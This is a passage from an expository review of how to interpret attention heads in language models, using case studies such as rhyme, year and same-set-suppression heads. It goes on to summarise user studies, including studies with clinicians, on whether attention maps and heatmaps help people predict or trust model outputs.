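The same example shows a limit of query-key attribution: it explains the score of one pair of tokens, but the weight also depends on all the other scores. If the poem also had a line break after "stream" with a score of 7.0, the weight on the break after "dream" would fall to about 0.50, but the table would stay the same. Kamath and colleagues can compute attributions for every position, including negative ones, but someone still has to look through them to find which competing positions mattered. Luger and colleagues likewise say that studying one link at a time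 would miss a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B".

For the real poetry head, the most important pair was a feature for the vowel sound at the end of a line and a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. Luger and colleagues then used output-value attribution to find out what the head moved. This method pairs features at the attended position with features the head's output produces at the query's position. The top pair was "the current token is a line break" and "say a line break". The head therefore helps the model end the line after the rhyme, by copying the line break that followed the earlier rhyming word. From the map alone, a reader might have guessed that the head was choosing the rhyme.

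Real attributions contain many more terms, and several can matter at once, as they did for the Aunt Sally prompt. The method also requires a large set of trained features, 10 million for HeadVis. Any part of the vectors that these features don't capture is left in the remainder.

### A head with three jobs

One of the line-width heads from the study by Gurnee and colleagues turned out to do much more than measure lines. In ordinary text, Luger and colleagues found three kinds of links:

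- From a line break to a previous one, which is the behaviour already known from the line-breaking task.
- From a later piece of a long word to an earlier one, as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".
- From the last three digits of a year to its first, because the model reads 1776 as the two tokens "1" and "776".

These three account for most of the examples Luger and colleagues saw. But links that look different to a reader might be processed the same way by the head, if the tokens produce similar queries and keys. To check this, they took the pairs of tokens for which the head's output was largest and applied principal component analysis, which projects vectors onto the few directions in which they vary most. The three kinds of links formed separate clusters for queries, keys and outputs.

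The clusters make it likely that the head has three jobs, but they don't prove it. Vectors can differ in directions that have no effect on the attention score, so Luger and colleagues treat such plots as a source of hypotheses. As a stronger test, they suggest building three heads that each do one of the jobs and checking whether together they reproduce the original head. Nobody has yet done this for the line-width head.

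In text containing a year, the attributions paired a feature for the token "1" with a feature for the three digits that follow, which suggested that the head responds to every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tried one year after another in the same prompt, they found that the head attends strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention maps nor the attributions had revealed this limit, and they do not explain why it falls there. Browsing strong examples shows where a head attends, so a reader would have had to notice that 1987 and later years were missing.

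### The answer-selection head on ordinary text

The third head came from Kamath and colleagues' work on multiple-choice questions. One prompt asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether the Second World War ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865. Several heads matched a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of the right option with a feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. The researchers could change the model's choice by suppressing the "correct answer" feature on that option and adding it to another, so "answer selection" was a good description on this task.

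The head's strongest examples in HeadVis included a task labelling text as positive or negative and a dialogue between two speakers, but no multiple-choice questions. The attention maps gave only a vague idea of what the examples had in common, which Luger and colleagues say is typical of heads in middle layers. The cluster plots didn't help either, because the queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud.

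The attributions suggested a common pattern. In each example examined, a feature at the query position indicated that the model was about to produce a particular kind of content, and a feature at the attended position marked that content as relevant. The head then copied the content from there. But the features differed each time. For instance, the feature for multiple-choice questions was never active together with the one for positive or negative sentiment. The head might therefore have one general function or many specific ones that look alike.

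Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that the matrix mapped to nearly the same direction. They found other features for relevant content, even though these were almost unrelated to "correct answer" in the residual stream. The key matrix makes them similar, which suggests that the head treats them as one kind of thing. When they did the same for a year feature in the line-width head, its nearest neighbours were all about years.

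Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single, broad job, but they are not fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples and had no description precise enough to predict which tokens the head would attend to. Almost any example can seem to fit a loose pattern such as "content that is about to be relevant".

### The head that attends to the odd one out

For the fourth head, the attention maps suggested the wrong relationship. HeadVis lists the tokens that give and receive the most attention on average, and for this head both lists were mostly places, with some people and sports teams. An obvious guess is that the head links places and people that belong together.

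Two examples didn't fit. In one, the head attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is better known for playing for the Nets. In the other, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

The basketball example led Luger and colleagues to write their own sentences. The head attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did. It attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe. The researchers then generated 185 sentences, each saying that five cities were in the same country when one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head's attention from the country's name was stronger to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If the head had ignored where the cities were, this would have happened about 20% of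 the time.

To see how this works, Luger and colleagues computed a query for each country and keys for its cities, subtracted the average, and compared their directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities were slightly similar (0.17 on average). After the head's query and key matrices were applied, the similarity was −0.47, while for cities in other countries it was close to zero (0.01). The head thus converts similarity between a country and its cities into lower attention, which Luger and colleagues call same-set suppression.

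A bright cell can therefore result from low scores elsewhere. Suppose a head gives four of a country's own cities a score of −2 each and a foreign city a score of 0. If the head attends to nothing else, the softmax gives the foreign city 0.65 and each of the others 0.09. The foreign city gets the most attention only because the head matched the country negatively with its own cities, but the map makes it look as if the head had matched the country with the foreign city.

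This still didn't explain the link from "Ivory" to "a". Query-key attribution showed that the most important pair was an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a". The text was about a trip to Zambia, but the word "a" has nothing to do with the country. Luger and colleagues therefore ranked the other heads by how strongly they attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity earlier in the text. They found a head in an earlier layer that attended to "chikumbuso" and wrote the Zambian features at "a" that the later head read.

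Next they replaced "Ivory Coast" with other places and measured the attention to "a".

| Place in the text | Attention weight on "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast (original) | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries | 0.27 (median) |

Same-set suppression predicts the low values for Zambia and Lusaka. But the original weight was also unusually high. Replacing Ivory Coast with a typical African country lowered it by 0.60, about three quarters of the drop seen with Zambia, so something else about Ivory Coast, or about the tokens of its name, probably contributed. Removing the features that the earlier head writes at "a" and checking whether the attention disappears would test that head's role directly. Luger and colleagues report only that the features the earlier head writes match those the later head reads.

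This example from a working language model shows why the labels on an attention map can mislead. "Ivory" attended to information about Zambia that was stored at "a". Someone who read the map as a link between those two words would probably dismiss it as noise, even though the head was behaving much as it did in the test sentences. The public version of HeadVis can't rank heads by their attention between two chosen tokens, so this step is harder for outside researchers to repeat.

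Luger and colleagues say they only partially understand the head. When they returned to its ordinary examples, they found that some had nothing to do with places, and others linked places from the same region with no odd one out. Their tests also measured what changed the head's attention, but not how that attention affects the model's output.

### Starting from a known feature

Query-key attribution can find a feature that nobody was looking for, such as the Zambian feature at "a", but it needs a set of trained features to choose from. Contrastive covariance, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2026, needs no trained features, but the researcher has to decide beforehand which feature to look for.

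The method compares pairs of queries and keys that share a feature with pairs that do not. Suppose each vector has two entries. The first is 1 for fruit and −1 for animals, and the second represents something unrelated. The product of the first entries is then 1 for pairs from the same category and −1 for pairs from different categories, while the product of the second entries has the same average in both groups. Subtracting the different-category averages from the same-category averages gives 2 for the first entry and 0 for the second, which isolates the part of the vectors that encodes the category. In a real head, the method averages the products of every entry of the query with every entry of the key, then finds the few directions that account for most of the difference between the two groups.

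Lee and colleagues applied this to heads in Llama 3.1 8B that pick out items of a requested category from a list. For each of five categories, including fruit, animals and vehicles, a single direction in the queries and one in the keys captured the difference. To test these directions, they took two tokens, such as a fruit and an animal, and swapped the parts of their keys that lay along them. Much of the attention moved from one token to the other, far more than when they swapped random directions. Some attention did not move, so the heads must also use features that the method hadn't isolated.

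Lee and colleagues also studied prompts that list which object is in which box, followed by a question about where one object is. Some heads used both the object's identity and its place in the order, matching the second object to the second box, for example. Order took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. Swapping both parts moved most of the attention. They could then divide each attention score into a part due to order, a part due to identity and an unexplained remainder. In one example, the order part favoured a wrong box, but this was mostly not visible in the final attention weights.

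This division is imprecise if the directions for order and identity overlap, because the shared part counts towards whichever the researcher removes first. In experiments with small artificial heads, the method also failed to recover the right number of dimensions when a head had too few for both features and had to compress them. Lee and colleagues don't know how often this happens in real models.

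The two methods suit different stages of an investigation. Attribution is better for suggesting explanations for a puzzling link, and contrastive covariance is better for measuring how much of a head's behaviour a specific idea explains. The main problem with the answer-selection head is that nobody can yet state precisely what idea would explain its behaviour, and neither method would have helped much with that.

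### Descriptions precise enough to test

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) describe heads with computer programs to avoid vagueness. They gave a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, a summary of a head's largest attention weights on simple stories and asked it for a Python program that would predict the whole attention grid from the text alone. They scored each prediction by intersection over union. This compares the real and predicted weights in each cell, then divides the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones, so a perfect match scores 100%. The best programs averaged 69% for GPT-2 and 79% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

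A program can also replace the head's attention weights in the model, which gives a causal test of how well the program describes the head. In the best case, replacing a quarter of the heads this way raised perplexity by 16%. Using programs of the wrong kind raised perplexity by over 1,000% by the time 5% to 10% of heads had been replaced.

Sinks make these results look better than they are. If a head puts 0.9 of its weight on the first token and 0.1 on another, a program that always chooses the first token scores 0.9/1.1, or 82%, while missing everything else the head does. Hayes and colleagues replaced the best-matched heads first and suspect that these were largely sinks. In TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, removing heads did about as little harm as replacing them with programs, up to roughly a quarter of all heads. The programs had a clear advantage only beyond that point. For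 99.9% of TinyLlama's heads, the best program was written for a different head, so many of the programs are general templates rather than accounts of what a particular head does.

The programs receive only the words of the text. Predicting the link from "Ivory" to "a" would also require the information that "chikumbuso" is Zambian and that another head would copy this fact to "a". A precise description would be most useful for heads that depend on such information, but these heads are also the hardest to describe as programs.

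### Behaviours spread over several heads

Looking at one head at a time may also be the wrong approach for some behaviours. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained features to reproduce what an attention layer does. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the model needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and more features linked seemingly unrelated tokens. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced attention layers with thousands of much simpler units. About a quarter drew on several of the original heads. One unit, which predicts "you" after phrases that preceded it earlier in the text, was split almost equally between two heads in a small model, Pythia-160M.

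Luger and colleagues nevertheless write that they know of no confirmed case in a real language model. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a case, since they are looking for a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together. The earlier results show that a substitute for an attention layer works better when its parts can combine heads, which doesn't prove that the original layer is organised that way. In the Pythia example, both heads also behave like induction heads on their own, so a researcher could understand either without the other.

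## What people do with attention maps: user studies

Luger and colleagues could check their reading of an attention map by writing new sentences and running the model on them, but most people who see such a map have only the map itself. Experiments on whether it helps them mainly measure three things: whether people can predict the model's output, whether they can tell when the model is wrong, and how much they trust it. A map can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

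Many of these studies use "attention map" for any heatmap that marks important regions, including heatmaps computed from gradients in networks without attention heads. Readers see similar coloured patches either way, so findings about how readers react may carry over to real attention weights, though findings about how well a map reflects the model may not.

### Predicting the output

The best result for attention comes from Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*. They trained a recurrent network to classify film reviews as positive or negative. For each of 200 reviews, they showed two people the five words with the largest attention weights as a shuffled word cloud. Without seeing the review, the two people guessed the classifier's prediction correctly 89.25% of the time. With words selected using a gradient method, they were right 73.5% of the time.

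Attention clearly picked out words that conveyed the verdict, but this doesn't mean that the two people understood the classifier. The classifier was right about 92% of the time, so anyone who could tell whether a review was favourable would match it almost as often. A few strongly opinionated words are enough to tell, even if the classifier relied on other words. Treviso and Martins treat the score as a measure of plausibility. Their study had no comparison group that saw random words or the whole review, so it shows only that attention chose better words than the gradient.

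In a second task, the classifier judged whether one sentence followed from another. People saw the whole second sentence and four words from the first, chosen using either attention or gradients. They matched the classifier's answer 72% of the time with attention and 65.75% with gradients. On a larger set of examples, a simple program that saw only the second sentence matched it about 74% of the time. Much of a score like this can therefore come from the second sentence alone.

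Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, avoided this problem by choosing a task that people do badly. Their models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are right about 60% of the time, while a BERT classifier was right for 89.8% of reviews. The 173 participants, in groups of about 25, guessed a model's prediction for a review, then edited the review to make the model less confident. They saw its confidence change as they typed. In the training examples, most groups also saw highlighted words while editing. The test examples had no highlights, so participants could not infer the model's prediction from them.

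The table shows the results for BERT. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on altered versions of a text.

| Explanation during training | Correct guesses | Fall in BERT's confidence after test edits (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 |
| Word weights from a simple model that imitates BERT | 60.5% | 14.9 |
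| The same, plus a list of the 40 most telling words | 55.7% | 23.6 |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses. Integrated gradients helped people edit while the highlights were visible, but not afterwards. The clearest gain in the test came from the list of telling words, which showed people what BERT associated with fake reviews in general. When people see only highlights on a single review, they have to work out these general associations themselves. Arora and colleagues did not test attention, but shading words by attention weight has the same limitation.

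### Spotting the model's errors

A developer or a doctor often needs to know whether a particular answer from a model is wrong. In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) tested whether attention maps help people judge this, using a transformer that answers questions about photographs. Online workers saw a photograph and a question, predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and earned a bonus for accurate predictions. One group also saw the model's attention weights on the image, averaged over all heads in the last layer.

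Two more groups saw an attention map together with an error map. To make error maps, Ray and colleagues trained a second network to predict when the first would fail, then used gradients to highlight the regions that influenced that prediction. For one group, they chose the single most helpful attention head. For the other, the second network generated a map that imitated where people look instead of showing attention weights.

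| What workers saw besides the photograph and question | Correct predictions | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.2% | 64.0% | 49.3% |
| Average attention | 56.9% | 63.2% | 49.6% |
| Best attention head and error map | 60.0% | 59.5% | 60.4% |
| Imitation of human gaze and error map | 60.1% | 65.2% | 55.1% |

The ordinary attention map made no useful difference to workers' predictions of whether the model was right. Workers tended to expect a correct answer when the map highlighted the relevant part of the picture, but it did so about as often when the model was wrong as when it was right. The rank correlation between the map and where people look was 0.32 for correct answers and 0.31 for incorrect ones. In one example, the model called a dump truck a pickup while its attention was on the truck. A map like this can mislead a reader even if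 it accurately shows where the model attended, because the model can attend to the right object and still misidentify it.

Adding error maps helped a little. The abstract reports a 30% improvement, but the averages in the table differ by about three percentage points. Part of the change in the third row comes from workers being more suspicious overall, since they also doubted more of the correct answers. But they also became somewhat better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Without a map, they expected the model to succeed 13 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and with both maps the gap was 20 points.

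The attention map may have contributed nothing to this gain, because no group saw error maps alone. The second network correctly predicted the model's success about 70% of the time, more often than any group of workers, so a written warning that the answer was probably wrong might have helped more than either map.

Ray and colleagues also describe a map that would be useful without being faithful. It puts a blob in the centre of the image when the second network predicts that the answer will be correct, and scatters the highlights at random otherwise. It scored far higher than the real attention maps on their automatic measure of helpfulness, though they did not test it on people. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary punctuation heatmap works the same way.

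Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, asked whether heatmaps help when they do mark the features that matter. They divided 180 students into nine groups and showed them how a network classified photographs of birds. Eight of the groups each saw a different kind of explanation, and the ninth saw only the predictions. The students then judged which images the network would classify correctly. Akula and Zhu call the students' scores on this task "justified trust", but the scores measure how well people anticipate errors, not how confident they feel.

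The five groups shown heatmaps did not differ significantly from the group given no explanations. Students did significantly better with some other kinds of explanation, such as those describing what change to the picture would have changed the answer. The paper's title overstates this result, because the experiment did not test attention. The network, VGG-16, has no attention weights, and the heatmaps came from methods such as Grad-CAM, LIME and SmoothGrad. Akula and Zhu also relied on earlier studies for the assumption that such maps mark important features in image classification, and they do not report the trust scores. The experiment still gives a reason to doubt that faithfulness is enough to make a heatmap useful.

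### Clinicians using heatmaps

More recent studies test whether heatmaps improve the decisions of people who work with a model. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, recruited 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. Each was given three X-ray examinations of an arm or hand and asked whether anything was wrong. They answered once unaided, again after seeing a Grad-CAM heatmap, and a third time after seeing the AI's verdict and its confidence. The researchers deliberately used an AI that worked poorly on these images, giving the right verdict for only 12 of the 21 examinations.

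| Cases | Unaided | After the heatmap | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Injury or disease present | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |

The heatmap did not raise accuracy overall, and it lowered accuracy on X-rays where there was something to find. That drop was statistically significant, although the paper's text gives slightly different percentages for it. The heatmap also did not help people notice when the AI was wrong. The AI's verdict was more useful than the heatmap, but everyone saw the heatmap first, so the study can't show whether the heatmap changed how they used the verdict. Another limitation is that many participants viewed the X-rays on their phones.

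Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies with a total of 861 clinicians. In one of the stronger studies, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed 82.5% of brain scans correctly on their own and 87.7% with an AI's prediction. Adding a SmoothGrad heatmap raised this to 88.5%, not a significant improvement. When the heatmap changed a neurosurgeon's mind, the change was for the worse 31% of the time. In another of the stronger studies, 45 emergency physicians used an AI with Grad-CAM heatmaps during routine work and did not change their diagnoses.

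The review also describes an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, in which heatmaps did not make the radiologists less likely to follow incorrect advice. The researchers designed the heatmaps by hand, so a faulty heatmap method is a less likely cause. Some small studies found that heatmaps made diagnoses more accurate, but Ud Din and colleagues conclude that heatmaps more often improve clinicians' opinion of an AI than their decisions. Only two of the 101 uses of explanation methods they counted were attention maps, so this conclusion applies to attention weights mainly by analogy.

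### Trust and ratings

In the X-ray study, trust in the AI fell by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5 among both students and qualified radiographers. This was reasonable, since the AI was right 57% of the time, but part of the fall may be due to participants dropping out before the final question. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), a study of an AI that diagnoses a muscle disease, seven radiologists complained that the heatmaps were too broad. Five said they completely distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust. A trust score alone can't show whether a map helped, because whether distrust is desirable or harmful depends on how accurate the model is.

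Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, asked five medical experts how useful they found maps of real attention weights. Each expert sorted 200 research articles by type of study, with help from XLNet, a transformer that did the task very accurately. The maps marked the words of each abstract according to the attention they received in XLNet's last layer, averaged over the heads. In the comparisons reported, the experts gave the maps average ratings between about 1.6 and 2.6 out of 5, while they rated the model's stated probability above 4.

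The experts in Carvallo and colleagues' study preferred shaded backgrounds to bars under the words. Carvallo and colleagues think this conflicts with the principle that people read length more accurately than colour, but a preference does not show which display people read more accurately. They also do not report whether the experts sorted articles more accurately with the markings than without them.

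Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, in which 47 neurosurgeons rated five ways of explaining an AI that outlines anatomy during surgery. The heatmap of important regions had the lowest mean satisfaction score, 3.62, compared with 4.18 for a map of the AI's certainty. But the researchers had drawn the examples in image-editing software, so the scores reflect what surgeons would like to see and don't test what they could learn from a model's actual map.

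People can also think well of an attention map because it looks right. *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, showed five clinicians two attention maps for each of 20 cases, one from the original model and one from the same model after the study's correction. The clinicians chose the map that seemed more clinically reasonable and trustworthy, without knowing which was which. This is a fair test of how plausible the maps look, but it doesn't test how faithfully they reflect the model's computation.

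Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether people's ratings of explanations matched how much the explanations helped them. Participants rated explanations of a model's predictions, then predicted its output for altered versions of the same inputs. Higher ratings did not reliably go with more correct predictions, although the data could not rule out a modest link. Clinicians' judgements of their own understanding also seem unreliable. In a study of 27 ophthalmologists that Ud Din and colleagues summarise, participants often overestimated how well they understood the explanations.

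### Why the results differ

The film-review and photograph experiments gave people very different material, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. In the first, people saw only the words the attention map supplied, so informative words were bound to help. In the second, everyone could see the whole photograph and question, so the map could help only by adding information. Published attention figures usually resemble the second case, because the text appears along the axes.

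The studies also used different comparison groups. Attention maps did better than gradients on film reviews, while on photographs they did no better than no explanation. These results are compatible, since a map can be more useful than gradients and still not improve on having no explanation. To settle whether attention maps help with text, researchers could show people complete reviews with and without attention shading, and include as many wrong model verdicts as right ones. People could then no longer succeed by judging the review themselves and assuming that the model agrees.

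Averaged attention weights and Grad-CAM heatmaps are calculated differently, but neither helped people recognise errors in the experiments described here. Both show places in the input, while recognising an error usually requires knowing what the model concluded from those places, or how reliable it is on such cases. This may be why stated probabilities and lists of telling words helped people more. A more faithful heatmap would remove one source of error, but it still wouldn't show what the model concluded or how reliable it is.

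### Researchers as readers

None of these experiments tested interpretability researchers, who are the main audience for the attention figures in papers. Carvallo and colleagues note that work on tools such as BertViz and AttentionViz rarely evaluates how people perceive attention shown within a text. Yeh and colleagues interviewed experts about AttentionViz, but the experts' opinions have the same weakness as other ratings. There may be no published test of how accurately researchers read such figures. Specialists know about sinks and the causal mask, so they may avoid mistakes that radiographers or online workers would make, but they may also be quicker to see a familiar pattern.

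Such a test would be fairly easy to build from heads researchers have already studied. One group would see a text with its attention map, another would see only the text, and both would predict what happens when a word changes. The head that attends from "Ivory" to "a" would make a good test item, because a reader who dismissed that link as noise would not expect its weight to fall sharply when "Zambia" replaces "Ivory Coast".
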